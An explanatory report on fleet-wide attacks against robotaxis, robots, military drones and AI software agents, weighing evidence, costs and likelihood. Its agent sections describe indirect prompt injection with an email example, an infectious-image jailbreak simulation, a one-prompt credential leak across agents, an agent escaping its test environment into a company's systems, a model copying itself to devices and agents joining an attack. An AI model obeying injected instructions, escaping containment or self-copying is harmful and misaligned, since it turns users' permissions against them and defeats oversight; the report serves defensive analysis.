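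| Attack | Braking rate | Duration | Speed lost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.25 m/s² | 5 seconds | 4.5 km/h |
| Medium | 0.5 m/s² | 7.5 seconds | 13.5 km/h |
| Strong | 1.0 m/s² | 10 seconds | 36 km/h |

In light and medium traffic, the weak and medium attacks had very little effect. The strong attack lowered the average speed in medium traffic by more than 7 per cent. In heavy traffic, all three attacks seemed to reduce the number of vehicles getting through, by up to 3 per cent, or almost 300 an hour. Their effect on average speed in heavy traffic was unclear, and the researchers say they may need more simulations to determine it.

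The team valued people's time at $14 an hour and estimated the highest cost at $434 per kilometre per hour, or about $1,300 an hour for the whole stretch. That is modest for one road but could become large if the same attack affected highways across a country for months.

The team then tested whether a traffic authority could find the compromised cars from GPS data. They trained a program on the speeds of cars in normal traffic to flag unusual patterns. It caught 11 per cent of the compromised cars when the attack was strong and traffic was light, but less than 3 per cent in every other case. Under the strong attack in medium traffic, it flagged 2.4 per cent of the compromised cars and 2.0 per cent of the uncompromised ones, so it was hardly better than guessing. On a highway with 100,000 vehicles a day, a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 2,000 vehicles a day.

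The researchers also tried the attack on a Toyota RAV4 on a closed road. They connected a device to the car's internal network and used it to overwrite the cruise control's commands. The car braked steadily from 40 mph to a stop with nothing in front of it. Two intrusion detection programs for car networks missed almost all of the false commands because they check the timing or order of messages, not their content.

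This test shows that the car obeys false commands, but not that an outsider could break in and send them, because the team had physical access. Gunter and colleagues also didn't test whether drivers would notice an attack. Many would probably notice the strong one, which slows a car by 36 km/h for no visible reason, and they could switch off the cruise control.

A robotaxi has no driver who could report the problem, but its company has much better evidence than GPS speeds. The car's sensor records would show repeated braking on a clear road, unless the attacker had altered those too. The study is therefore good evidence that a traffic authority could miss the attack, but much weaker evidence that a fleet company could miss it if it checks its own records.

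### A robot that its operator can't take back

An operator's last defence against a misbehaving robot is often the emergency stop. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes flaws that could let an intruder who had taken over the four-legged robot's movement, cameras and emergency stop also lock out its operator. The operator would then probably be unable to stop the robot through the app.

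These flaws required access to the robot's local network, but an older version was easier to reach. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes how an attacker could record the traffic between the robot and its control tablet, then imitate the tablet and take full control. The robot accepted remote connections over 4G as well as Wi-Fi, and INCIBE scored the flaw as exploitable from outside the local network.

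Other flaws in the older version could let an attacker into the robot's own network. Its app contained encrypted Wi-Fi credentials, and anyone with physical access to the robot could plug in a Wi-Fi access point. INCIBE doesn't say whether these routes still work in the newer version, and neither advisory lists a fix. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could exploit 79 per cent of 1,134 assessed flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware.

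### Losing military drones, or having them turned on their owners

An attack could deprive an armed force of its drones when it needs them, or turn the drones on their owners. There is much more evidence for the first.

Most military drones depend on a radio link and satellite positioning, and an enemy can jam both. *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and described powerful Russian jamming systems along the front. Jamming affects the drones in one area and doesn't compromise the platform behind them. The Starlink shutdown is closer to a fleet-wide failure, because it disconnected drones through a network they shared.

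A force can also lose the use of its drones without any enemy action, because it no longer trusts them. In August 2017 the US Army ordered its units to stop using all DJI products because of concerns about cyber vulnerabilities.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, is some of the best public evidence on military software. Between 2012 and 2017, the Pentagon's test teams found serious flaws in nearly every weapon system they tested during development. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team made a system restart, and its operators didn't suspect an attack because they were used to unexplained crashes. The audit doesn't identify the weapons, so they may not have included drones, and some officials dismissed the tests as unrealistic.

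The evidence that outsiders can redirect a flying drone comes from cases involving one aircraft each. In 2012, University of Texas researchers used false GPS signals to make a small civilian helicopter drone descend, in a test arranged with the US Department of Homeland Security. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and claimed to have taken control of it electronically, but US officials blamed a malfunction.

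Turning armed drones on their owners would be much harder, because the attacker would need to send valid commands to many drones, make them treat friendly forces as targets, and get past any separate approval for firing. Drones that choose their own targets could make this easier, because the attacker could alter the shared software that distinguishes friendly forces from enemies instead of steering each drone.

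There is no well-documented public case of an outsider turning a fleet of armed drones on its owners. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such an incident secret, so the lack of public cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for robotaxis. Still, the public evidence gives commanders far more reason to plan for drones that don't work than for drones that attack their own side.

### Spying through cameras and microphones

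Covert surveillance may go unnoticed for longer than any other harm because the machine keeps working normally and there is no crash or delay to investigate. Intruders could watch a Vision 60's live video or read owners' conversations with Energize Lab's robots without disrupting the robots' normal use.

Cars have microphones too. In 2018 researchers Daan Keuper and Thijs Alkemade found flaws in the Volkswagen Golf GTE and the Audi A3 e-tron that would let an attacker track the car and listen to conversations inside. Consumer Watchdog says they didn't try to reach the systems that control the cars' movement, because they feared prosecution.

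Staff can spy on customers through the machines' cameras for years. In April 2023 Reuters reported, citing former employees, that groups of Tesla employees had shared private images and videos from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Tesla told Senator Markey that it now stores its robotaxis' data in encrypted or de-identified form, and opens it only in certain cases, such as after a safety-critical event. Encryption protects the recordings from somebody who steals a disk, but not from an employee or intruder whose account can open them.

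A company would probably notice an intruder who tried to watch its whole fleet live. If each car streamed video from one camera at 2 megabits a second (an invented but realistic figure), it would send 0.9 gigabytes an hour, and 4,000 cars would send 3.6 terabytes. But an intruder interested in one politician or one military base might watch only ten cars at a time. That would add 9 gigabytes an hour, which the company could easily miss among the fleet's normal traffic. The intruder could also copy old recordings from the company's servers without contacting a car.

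A robotaxi fleet is especially useful for surveillance because its cars pass the same homes, offices and government buildings every day. An intruder who combined their recordings might be able to follow one person across a city. Governments already worry about cameras on cars, and in 2021 China's armed forces barred Teslas from their compounds for this reason. A company that discovers an intruder can close the flaw quickly, but it can't recover any recordings the intruder copied. Without complete records of who opened which recordings, it may not be able to tell people whether someone was watching them.

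## What changes when the units are software agents?

A software agent is an AI program that acts on computer systems for a user, with that user's permissions. A compromised agent can't block a road, but it can read, delete or send almost anything its user can, and the attacker can be anywhere in the world. One company may run agents for thousands of customers, so an attacker who compromises its platform may gain all of those customers' permissions.

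### What an agent holds

An agent that manages somebody's calendar needs an *access token*, a string of characters that the calendar service accepts instead of a password. Unless the service makes other checks, anyone who copies the token can do whatever the agent could. Some tokens stay valid for months so the agent can keep working without asking its user to log in again.

An agent may also be able to access its user's files and run programs. Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can do both. In May 2026 AWS patched a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on a programmer's computer and steal working cloud credentials, according to SC Media. The attacker would put the commands in a software project's settings and wait for a programmer to open the project. The programmer first had to confirm that they trusted the project, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957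 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). This safeguard is fairly weak because programmers routinely open other people's projects.

Other systems trust an agent because they trust its user. A company's servers may accept code from it, and a colleague may open a file it sends. Even the agent's access to a language model is worth stealing. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or using a model at someone else's expense.

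### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is an attack that places instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. A language model receives its company's rules, its user's request and the document it is working on as one long piece of text. Developers train it to obey the rules and the request and to treat the document as information, but nothing guarantees that it will do so.

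Akamai's *Indirect Prompt Injection* distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the user types the malicious instruction, from indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides it in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the last three invoices to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it uses its own valid token, and the mail service receives what looks like an ordinary request. The attacker doesn't need an account on the platform.

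A robotaxi can reject an order that isn't signed with the company's key. That check doesn't protect a software agent from a malicious email, because the request to read the email really did come from the user.

In a large fleet, even a low success rate matters. Suppose a million agents each read 100 documents a day, one document in 10,000 contains a malicious instruction, and the agents obey one such instruction in 100. An attacker would still hijack 1,000,000 × 100 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 100 agents a day. (All these figures are invented.)

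AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that two of its coding tools could run certain commands without a human's approval, and that invisible characters could disguise malicious text. An attack needed an open chat session and a deliberate attempt to access the malicious file, which limits how far it could go by itself. Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection by August 2026.

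### Amazon Q, Salesloft Drift and Moltbook

In the three best-documented cases, the platform's source code, tokens or database were easier to reach than the agents, so nobody had to fool one with a web page or an email.

In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to a token in the company's build process that had wider permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to change the extension's public source code, and AWS released the change to customers in version 1.84.0, much as SolarWinds had distributed its own corrupted software.

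The attacker inserted code to make the extension call the Q agent at startup, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, a public record of the flaw. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the inserted commands would have deleted users' files and cloud resources. But a syntax error stopped the code from reaching the agent, and AWS says the code changed nothing on customers' systems. AWS revoked the credentials and released a clean version.

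AWS's controls had failed by then, and customers were mostly lucky that the attacker made a mistake. It's uncertain how much damage working code would have done, because some agents might have refused to delete everything.

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores records about a company's clients. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from these accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, conclude that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services.

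Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected, though there may have been fewer actual thefts, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). The attackers also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesforce accepted the tokens because its customers had authorised Drift to use them, and the attackers did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself.

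Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. In early 2026, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* revealed that Moltbook's database was open to the public. The security firm Wiz had independently found the same problem. The site's code contained a database key, which is normal for that type of database if the owner also limits what each caller can open, but Moltbook had set no limits. Its founder had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" and used AI to build the site.

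Anyone could read the keys of 1.5 million agents and post as any of them, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, and Wiz changed one as a test. Moltbook closed the last gap just over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. SiliconANGLE (2026) found no evidence that anybody had exploited the exposed data before then.

A Moltbook key controls an agent's account on the site, not the program on its owner's computer, so the claim that anyone could "take control" of these agents is true only in a limited sense. An attacker might have got further by editing malicious instructions into popular posts, where thousands of agents could have read them. Some private messages also contained working credentials, including keys to OpenAI's services.

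The figure of 1.5 million also calls for some caution, because the accounts belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and Moltbook had no way to tell whether an AI or a human was posting.

### A later theft of keys

In October 2026 attackers broke into OpenCode Console, a service that lets teams of programmers share access to AI models. Console stores each team's keys for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so one break-in could expose accounts at all three. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the attackers reached an old system that OpenCode was shutting down.

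Some users then found unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). OpenCode connected the theft to a *distillation* attack, in which someone collects one model's answers to train another.

The breach affected 1.4 per cent of Console users, but OpenCode didn't say how many people that was. The founder's claim of 13 million monthly users covers the whole OpenCode platform, so it is little help in estimating how many people used Console. Salesloft Drift therefore remains the largest of these thefts with a published count of possible victims.

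### Can one agent's instructions spread to the rest?

An instruction can spread if an agent that obeys it also passes it on. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with up to a million agents. The agents used LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model that handles images and text.

In each round, the program paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album of recent images and asked a question about it. The other answered and saved the image in its own album. The researchers altered an image so that agents would tend to pick it and then produce harmful text of the attacker's choice. Each conversation could therefore copy the image to another album without further work by the attacker.

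Their equation for the spread is:

d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

The symbols mean:

- *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, from 0 to 1.
- *t* is time in rounds, so d*c*/d*t* is the change in that share per round.
- *β* is the chance that an agent carrying the image passes it to a partner without it, when the carrier asks the question.
- *γ* is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, for example when newer images push it out of a full album.

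The first term counts new carriers. In a random pair, the chance that the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't is *c*(1 − *c*). The equation divides by two because there are half as many pairs as agents. The second term counts the carriers that lose the image.

The image spreads if *β* is greater than 2*γ*, and the share of carriers then settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. Otherwise it dies out. This is the same threshold as for the robot worm, which spreads only if *R* is above one. An agent carries the image for 1/*γ* rounds on average and passes on up to *β*/2 copies per round, so *R* = *β*/(2*γ*).

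Suppose *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.1 and 1 per cent of the agents carry the image. New carriers add 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 2 = 0.00396 in a round, and losses remove 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The share rises to about 1.3 per cent and eventually settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 per cent. *R* is 4. Starting from one carrier in a million, the image would reach half of the agents in about 47 rounds.

Now suppose the agents clear their albums more often, which raises *γ* to 0.5. New carriers still add 0.00396 to the share, but losses remove 0.005, so it falls to about 0.9 per cent and keeps falling towards zero. *R* is 0.8. The company can stop the spread without making agents immune, as long as they lose the image faster than they pass it on.

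In the million-agent simulation, almost every agent had produced the harmful text before the 32nd round. The paper's abstract describes infecting a single agent, but the researchers started this run with the image in 1,024 agents to save computation. Starting with one agent would add only about 14 rounds if carriers always passed the image on and never lost it.

The simulation's design is a bigger limitation. Most business agents probably don't chat with random strangers and save whatever images they receive. The researchers also needed access to the model to design the image. For a group that mixed two kinds of model, they designed it to work on both. Ordinary prompt injection, using either text or an image with written instructions, infected none of the 256 agents they tried it on.

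Memory size also made a large difference. In one test, 78 per cent of agents produced the harmful text in the 16th round when albums held ten images, and 54 per cent did when albums held two. The smaller albums slowed the spread but didn't stop it. The simulation is good evidence that a shared model and a shared memory can make infection very fast, but it can't show how fast an instruction would spread among today's commercial agents.

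### Tests on deployed agents

Researchers have since attacked agent products that people use, but mostly to test whether they could hijack an agent, not how far an instruction would spread. In June 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) covered Tenet Security's work on tricking coding agents into running an attacker's code. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July, four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and the memories that agents keep between tasks.

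The test closest to a fleet-wide takeover came in October 2026. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a summary of an article in The Decoder, describes how Zenity Labs attacked Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for business agents. One malicious prompt made a publicly accessible agent reveal its temporary credentials. By default, those credentials gave access to every other agent in the same customer's account and region. The researchers could read private conversations, steal stored credentials and alter the agents' long-term memory.

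Nothing spread from agent to agent in this attack, so the infection equation doesn't apply. The attacker used the first agent to reach the rest through shared permissions, which is faster than a worm and probably more realistic. The damage was limited to one customer's account in one region, but a customer who kept all its agents there could lose them all. Nobody seems to have published measurements of *β* and *γ* for agents in commercial use.

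Another kind of worm copies the whole model. Anthropic tested this in a simplified environment with some protections removed. In four of five attempts, the model GLM-5.2 spread another model to all eight devices, according to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*. Each new copy could take days to make, whereas a malicious instruction can spread in a single message. Anthropic says fully autonomous, self-copying AI does not exist yet.

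Large groups of agents can already act together. According to the research organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no outside attacker was directing them.

### How do agents compare with vehicles?

An attack on agents is usually faster to carry out and harder to trace than one on vehicles. The table compares the typical case.

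| | Vehicles | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Seconds for a crash, hours for a traffic jam | Minutes for a data theft |
| Distance | Harm happens where the vehicle is | Harm can reach any system the agent can |
| Cutting off access | May leave vehicles in the road | Usually leaves nothing to collect |
| Reversibility | Stopped cars can drive again, but injuries may be permanent | Backups can restore deleted files, but nobody can recall stolen copies |
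| Establishing what happened | Sensor records and physical traces | Logs that often show only the customer's account |

The best evidence on speed comes from attackers' own agents, not from hijacked ones. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that an agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked credentials, used them to break into a cloud account and stole data, all within five minutes. A hijacked agent could be even quicker because it already has credentials. By contrast, Waymo had about five hours' warning in San Francisco's blackout.

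Fast attempts don't always succeed. One group used the same tool, ARTEX, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, but the security firm CrowdStrike confirmed only nine cases in which the group got in and continued to operate. There may be others that CrowdStrike couldn't confirm.

Agents are also more useful to an attacker because they can act at a distance. A robotaxi has to be in San Francisco to block a street there, but a stolen token can work from another continent. The Drift attackers didn't have to be near any of their victims. An agent that controls physical equipment could still hurt people, but most agents can harm only data, accounts and money.

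The biggest advantage of software agents over physical machines is that their access is easier to cut off. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token. A robotaxi company would have much more reason to hesitate, because cutting off all its cars at once might strand passengers and block ambulances.

But the Drift attackers had already had access for at least 12 days, and revoking the tokens did not disable the other passwords and keys in the stolen data. Each customer had to find and replace those separately. On 28 August, Google widened its warning and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised, not just those for Salesforce.

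The advice to OpenCode's customers was to create new keys, move every program over to them, revoke the old keys and then check that the old keys no longer worked. Any program they forgot to move would stop working once its old key was revoked, and a thief could continue to use any key they forgot to revoke. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the advice also warns against assuming a key is safe because nobody seems to have misused it.

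An attacker can also alter an agent's long-term memory. Fixing the original flaw doesn't undo the change, so the agent may keep acting on it. The company has to find and remove the false memory or restore an older copy, but restoring it may also erase things the customer wanted the agent to remember.

The hardest problem is often establishing why an agent did something in a customer's name. Suppose a log shows that a customer's agent deleted a folder. The customer may have asked for this, the agent may have misunderstood a request, or the agent may have obeyed an instruction hidden in an email. The token and account are the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a record of everything the agent read before it acted. Many customers would not want a company to keep that record, since it could contain their private messages.

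Good logs still help. The Drift attackers deleted the records of their search jobs, but Salesforce's event logs survived, so customers could check what the attackers had taken. Moltbook was in a worse position because outsiders could edit any post, so even a perfect log of an agent's actions might not have shown what the agent had originally read.

Detection can also come late. In an incident disclosed in November 2026, a security researcher's agent escaped its test environment and broke into a sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. WorkOS acknowledged that it was slow to detect the unauthorised requests. The researcher, who had not intended the break-in, came forward and confirmed that the data was deleted. A criminal would have had no reason to help, leaving the company to work out from its own records what the agent had taken.

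## Who would attack a fleet, and how likely is it?

Criminals and states are the most likely serious attackers. Criminals mostly want money, which they can usually get without interfering with a vehicle, while states have good reasons to spy quietly or save their access for a conflict. Nobody is publicly known to have taken over a large number of moving vehicles, but driverless fleets are so new that this is weak evidence of safety. AI is also making some stages of an attack much cheaper.

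### What different attackers want

The preferences in the table are inferences from past attacks and from what each group would gain.

| Attacker | Main aim | Usual means | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money | Stolen accounts, shared tools, bribes | Stopping the company's work, or copying data |
| States | Intelligence, and an advantage in a conflict | Skilled staff, years of preparation, legal power over suppliers | Spying in peacetime, stopping in a war |
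| Terrorists | Deaths and fear | Often little technical skill | Steering |
| Political activists | Attention | Ordinary accounts, street protest, some hacking | Stopping, briefly and in public |
| Pranksters | Amusement or reputation | Ordinary accounts, or a flaw they came across | False destinations |

Terrorists have the strongest reason to steer vehicles into people, but they have easier ways to do it, such as driving a lorry themselves, as the attacker in Nice did. When Islamic State used small drones in Iraq and Syria, it bought ordinary ones and armed them, which is much simpler than breaking into somebody else's fleet. A group could still hire a hacker or recruit an employee of a fleet company, so its lack of skill offers only limited protection.

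Activists can stop robotaxis without any hacking. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and in June 2025 people set several Waymo cars on fire during protests in Los Angeles. Pranksters often use similar methods and mean less harm, but a prank command sent to a whole fleet could still delay an ambulance.

The groups increasingly share tools, such as the AI attack program ARTEX, which anyone with a copy can run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that Microsoft had seen four China-linked groups and two North Korean ones using it by late November 2026. South Korean police arrested seven suspected gang members over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.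 A fleet company that finds ARTEX on its network therefore can't tell from the tool alone whether the attacker is a gang or a government.

### Extortion without touching a vehicle

In September 2025 a cyberattack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) halted its production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents by their effect on the economy, estimated that the attack cost the UK between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion, most likely £1.9 billion (Retail Systems, *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*). The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep JLR's suppliers going.

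The attack on Jaguar Land Rover harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The article links the attack to a loose hacking collective called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. There is no public evidence that the attackers interfered with cars on the road.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a ransom demand either, and the centre's estimate leaves out any ransom, according to ITPro's report on the Jaguar Land Rover attack. But the case shows how much pressure an extortionist could apply. Analysts put the losses at around £50 million a week, or £250 million over five weeks. A £20 million ransom would have looked cheap to a company that believed paying would restart production.

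A criminal could put a robotaxi company under the same kind of pressure by locking the computers that assign rides and take payments. The cars could finish their trips and park, but the company would earn nothing until it restored those computers. The criminal would not need a signing key or any knowledge of how the cars drive.

### Access saved for a conflict

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA and the FBI jointly warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had broken into the office networks of US organisations in communications, energy, transport and water. In some cases the group had kept its access for at least five years.

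The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. They have published much more evidence of the access than of the plan, which they inferred partly from the group's choice of targets. Many of the targets had little value for ordinary spying. A state that wanted only information, for example, would have had little reason to keep access to a small water utility for years. China denies involvement.

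They did not report that Volt Typhoon had entered a robotaxi platform. But a fleet would suit the same strategy, because a state could watch through the cars' cameras for years and stop the cars on the first day of a war. Keeping that access would take work, because a company that replaces its software and keys may shut out an intruder without noticing.

### Why has nobody taken over a fleet?

Mass hijackings have not happened partly because steering moving vehicles is difficult. That difficulty explains much less well why there have been no deliberate mass stoppages, which take less skill. The attack on Viasat's modems suggests that a capable state could already cause one.

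Criminals probably leave fleets alone mainly because they can make money more easily by stealing data. The South Korean gang stole about 8.2 million records, according to iAfrica. Stolen records have established buyers, but a thief would have trouble selling control of a moving taxi.

Attackers may also fear retaliation. In 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast in response. The group said it only wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. About a week after the attack, it announced that it was closing, and US authorities later recovered a large part of the ransom. Governments would probably react even more strongly to deaths, and NATO has held since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual-defence clause. But fear of retaliation would do little to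 stop a state already at war or terrorists willing to die.

Finally, researchers have reported many flaws before anybody misused them, including those in Tesla's server and in DJI's and SharkNinja's vacuums. The public cases probably make such early reporting look more common than it is, because someone who finds a flaw and saves it for later doesn't publish it.

Possible gaps in the record are also a reason to be less reassured. A company may never discover an intruder who only reads data, and may keep quiet about one it does discover. A hijacking of hundreds of moving cars would be very hard to hide, so secrecy is a weak reason to doubt the record on hijackings. A stoppage is easier to misreport because outsiders often depend on the company to explain it.

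Most driverless fleets are also very new. Dnistran reports in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* that Motional started paid driverless rides in Las Vegas with a handful of cars. Uber, Nuro and the carmaker Lucid began testing without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026 and expect to open to the public in early 2027.

In July 2017, well before these services existed, Elon Musk told US state governors that "somebody achieving a fleet-wide hack" was one of the biggest concerns for autonomous vehicles, according to Security Today's *Preventing a “Fleet-wide” Hack is Tesla’s Top Security Priority* (2017). He imagined a prankster sending every self-driving Tesla to Rhode Island, which he thought would end the company.

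Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* discusses Musk's warning alongside the flaws that Jason Hughes found in Tesla's central server the same year. Those flaws made Musk's example more realistic than it sounded, although Teslas could not yet drive themselves across the country. The warning is good evidence that Tesla knew about the problem, but it doesn't show how likely an attack was.

### How little a clean record proves

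A *fleet-year* is one company's fleet operating for one year. Suppose that takeovers happen at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* per fleet-year. The chance of seeing none in *N* fleet-years is *e*⁻ʳᴺ, where *e* is about 2.718. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often look for the rate at which such a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

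*e*⁻ʳᴺ = 0.05, so *r* = (ln 20)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

This is called the 95 per cent upper bound. For 50 clean fleet-years (an illustrative total), it is 3/50, or about 6 per cent a year. If ten fleets each ran that risk, the chance of at least one takeover in the next year would be about 45 per cent.

The true rate may be far below the bound, but we can't tell from the record how far. The table gives the chance of 50 clean fleet-years at different true rates.

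| True yearly rate | Chance of 50 clean fleet-years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 6% | 5% |
| 3% | 22% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

A clean record would be unsurprising whether the annual rate was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 clean fleet-years, which ten companies with one fleet each would need 300 years to collect.

High mileage doesn't solve this problem. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways*. That is a lot of evidence about crashes, because each mile is another chance to crash. But all those miles depended on one company's platform, which has carried the public in driverless cars only since 2020, so they amount to about six fleet-years of evidence about attacks on a fleet.

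Undisclosed incidents weaken the bound further. If only half of all takeovers became public, 50 fleet-years without a reported takeover would be consistent with a rate as high as 12 per cent a year.

A deliberate attacker also violates the assumption that attacks are random and independent. A state that is saving its access for a war may do nothing for years and then stop several fleets on the same day. Ten companies each operating for five peaceful years provide 50 fleet-years of data but almost no information about what that state would do in a war. Criminals copy methods that work, so one successful attack could quickly lead to others.

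Fleets are also growing, and larger fleets are more attractive targets. Uber's original agreement with Lucid and Nuro was for at least 20,000 robotaxis over six years (Gil, 2026, *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*). That is more than four times Waymo's present fleet. If only ten of the 50 clean fleet-years came from fleets big enough to interest a serious attacker, the upper bound for such fleets would be 3/10, or about 30 per cent a year.

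### How does AI change the cost of an attack?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks. The table shows how many runs reached the final goal.

| Range | Published in 2026 | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, an office network | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
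| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | May | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened research company | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take human experts about 20 hours. In the April test, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The network was small and weakly defended, had no security staff to respond, and contained a planted route to success. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covers the better results in May.

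Zero Energy, which AISI reported on 1 December, was much harder because it had stronger protections and no planted attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models were told to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, but not how to do it. They proposed ideas, tested them and built some of their own tools.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

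At these prices, attackers can afford to fail often. If an attacker spends $168 on each of 1,000 companies and gets into only 1 per cent of them, each success costs $16,800, which is tiny compared with JLR's estimated losses of £50 million a week.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no people or AI systems were defending the network. One important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence for that one network, but they are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22 per cent. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of 12 successes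 in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable view of the models' test performance, because a bigger budget or a human helper could improve it, but it is less convincing as a guide to attacks on a guarded company. An earlier evaluation by the security firm Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model scored 52 per cent for evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51, and had no success against fully hardened targets.

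Zero Energy's simulated network also had no cloud services, which fleet companies use heavily. And administrative control of an office network doesn't by itself let an attacker produce a validly signed update. AI therefore makes data theft and extortion easier right away, while the later steps needed to steer cars remain difficult.

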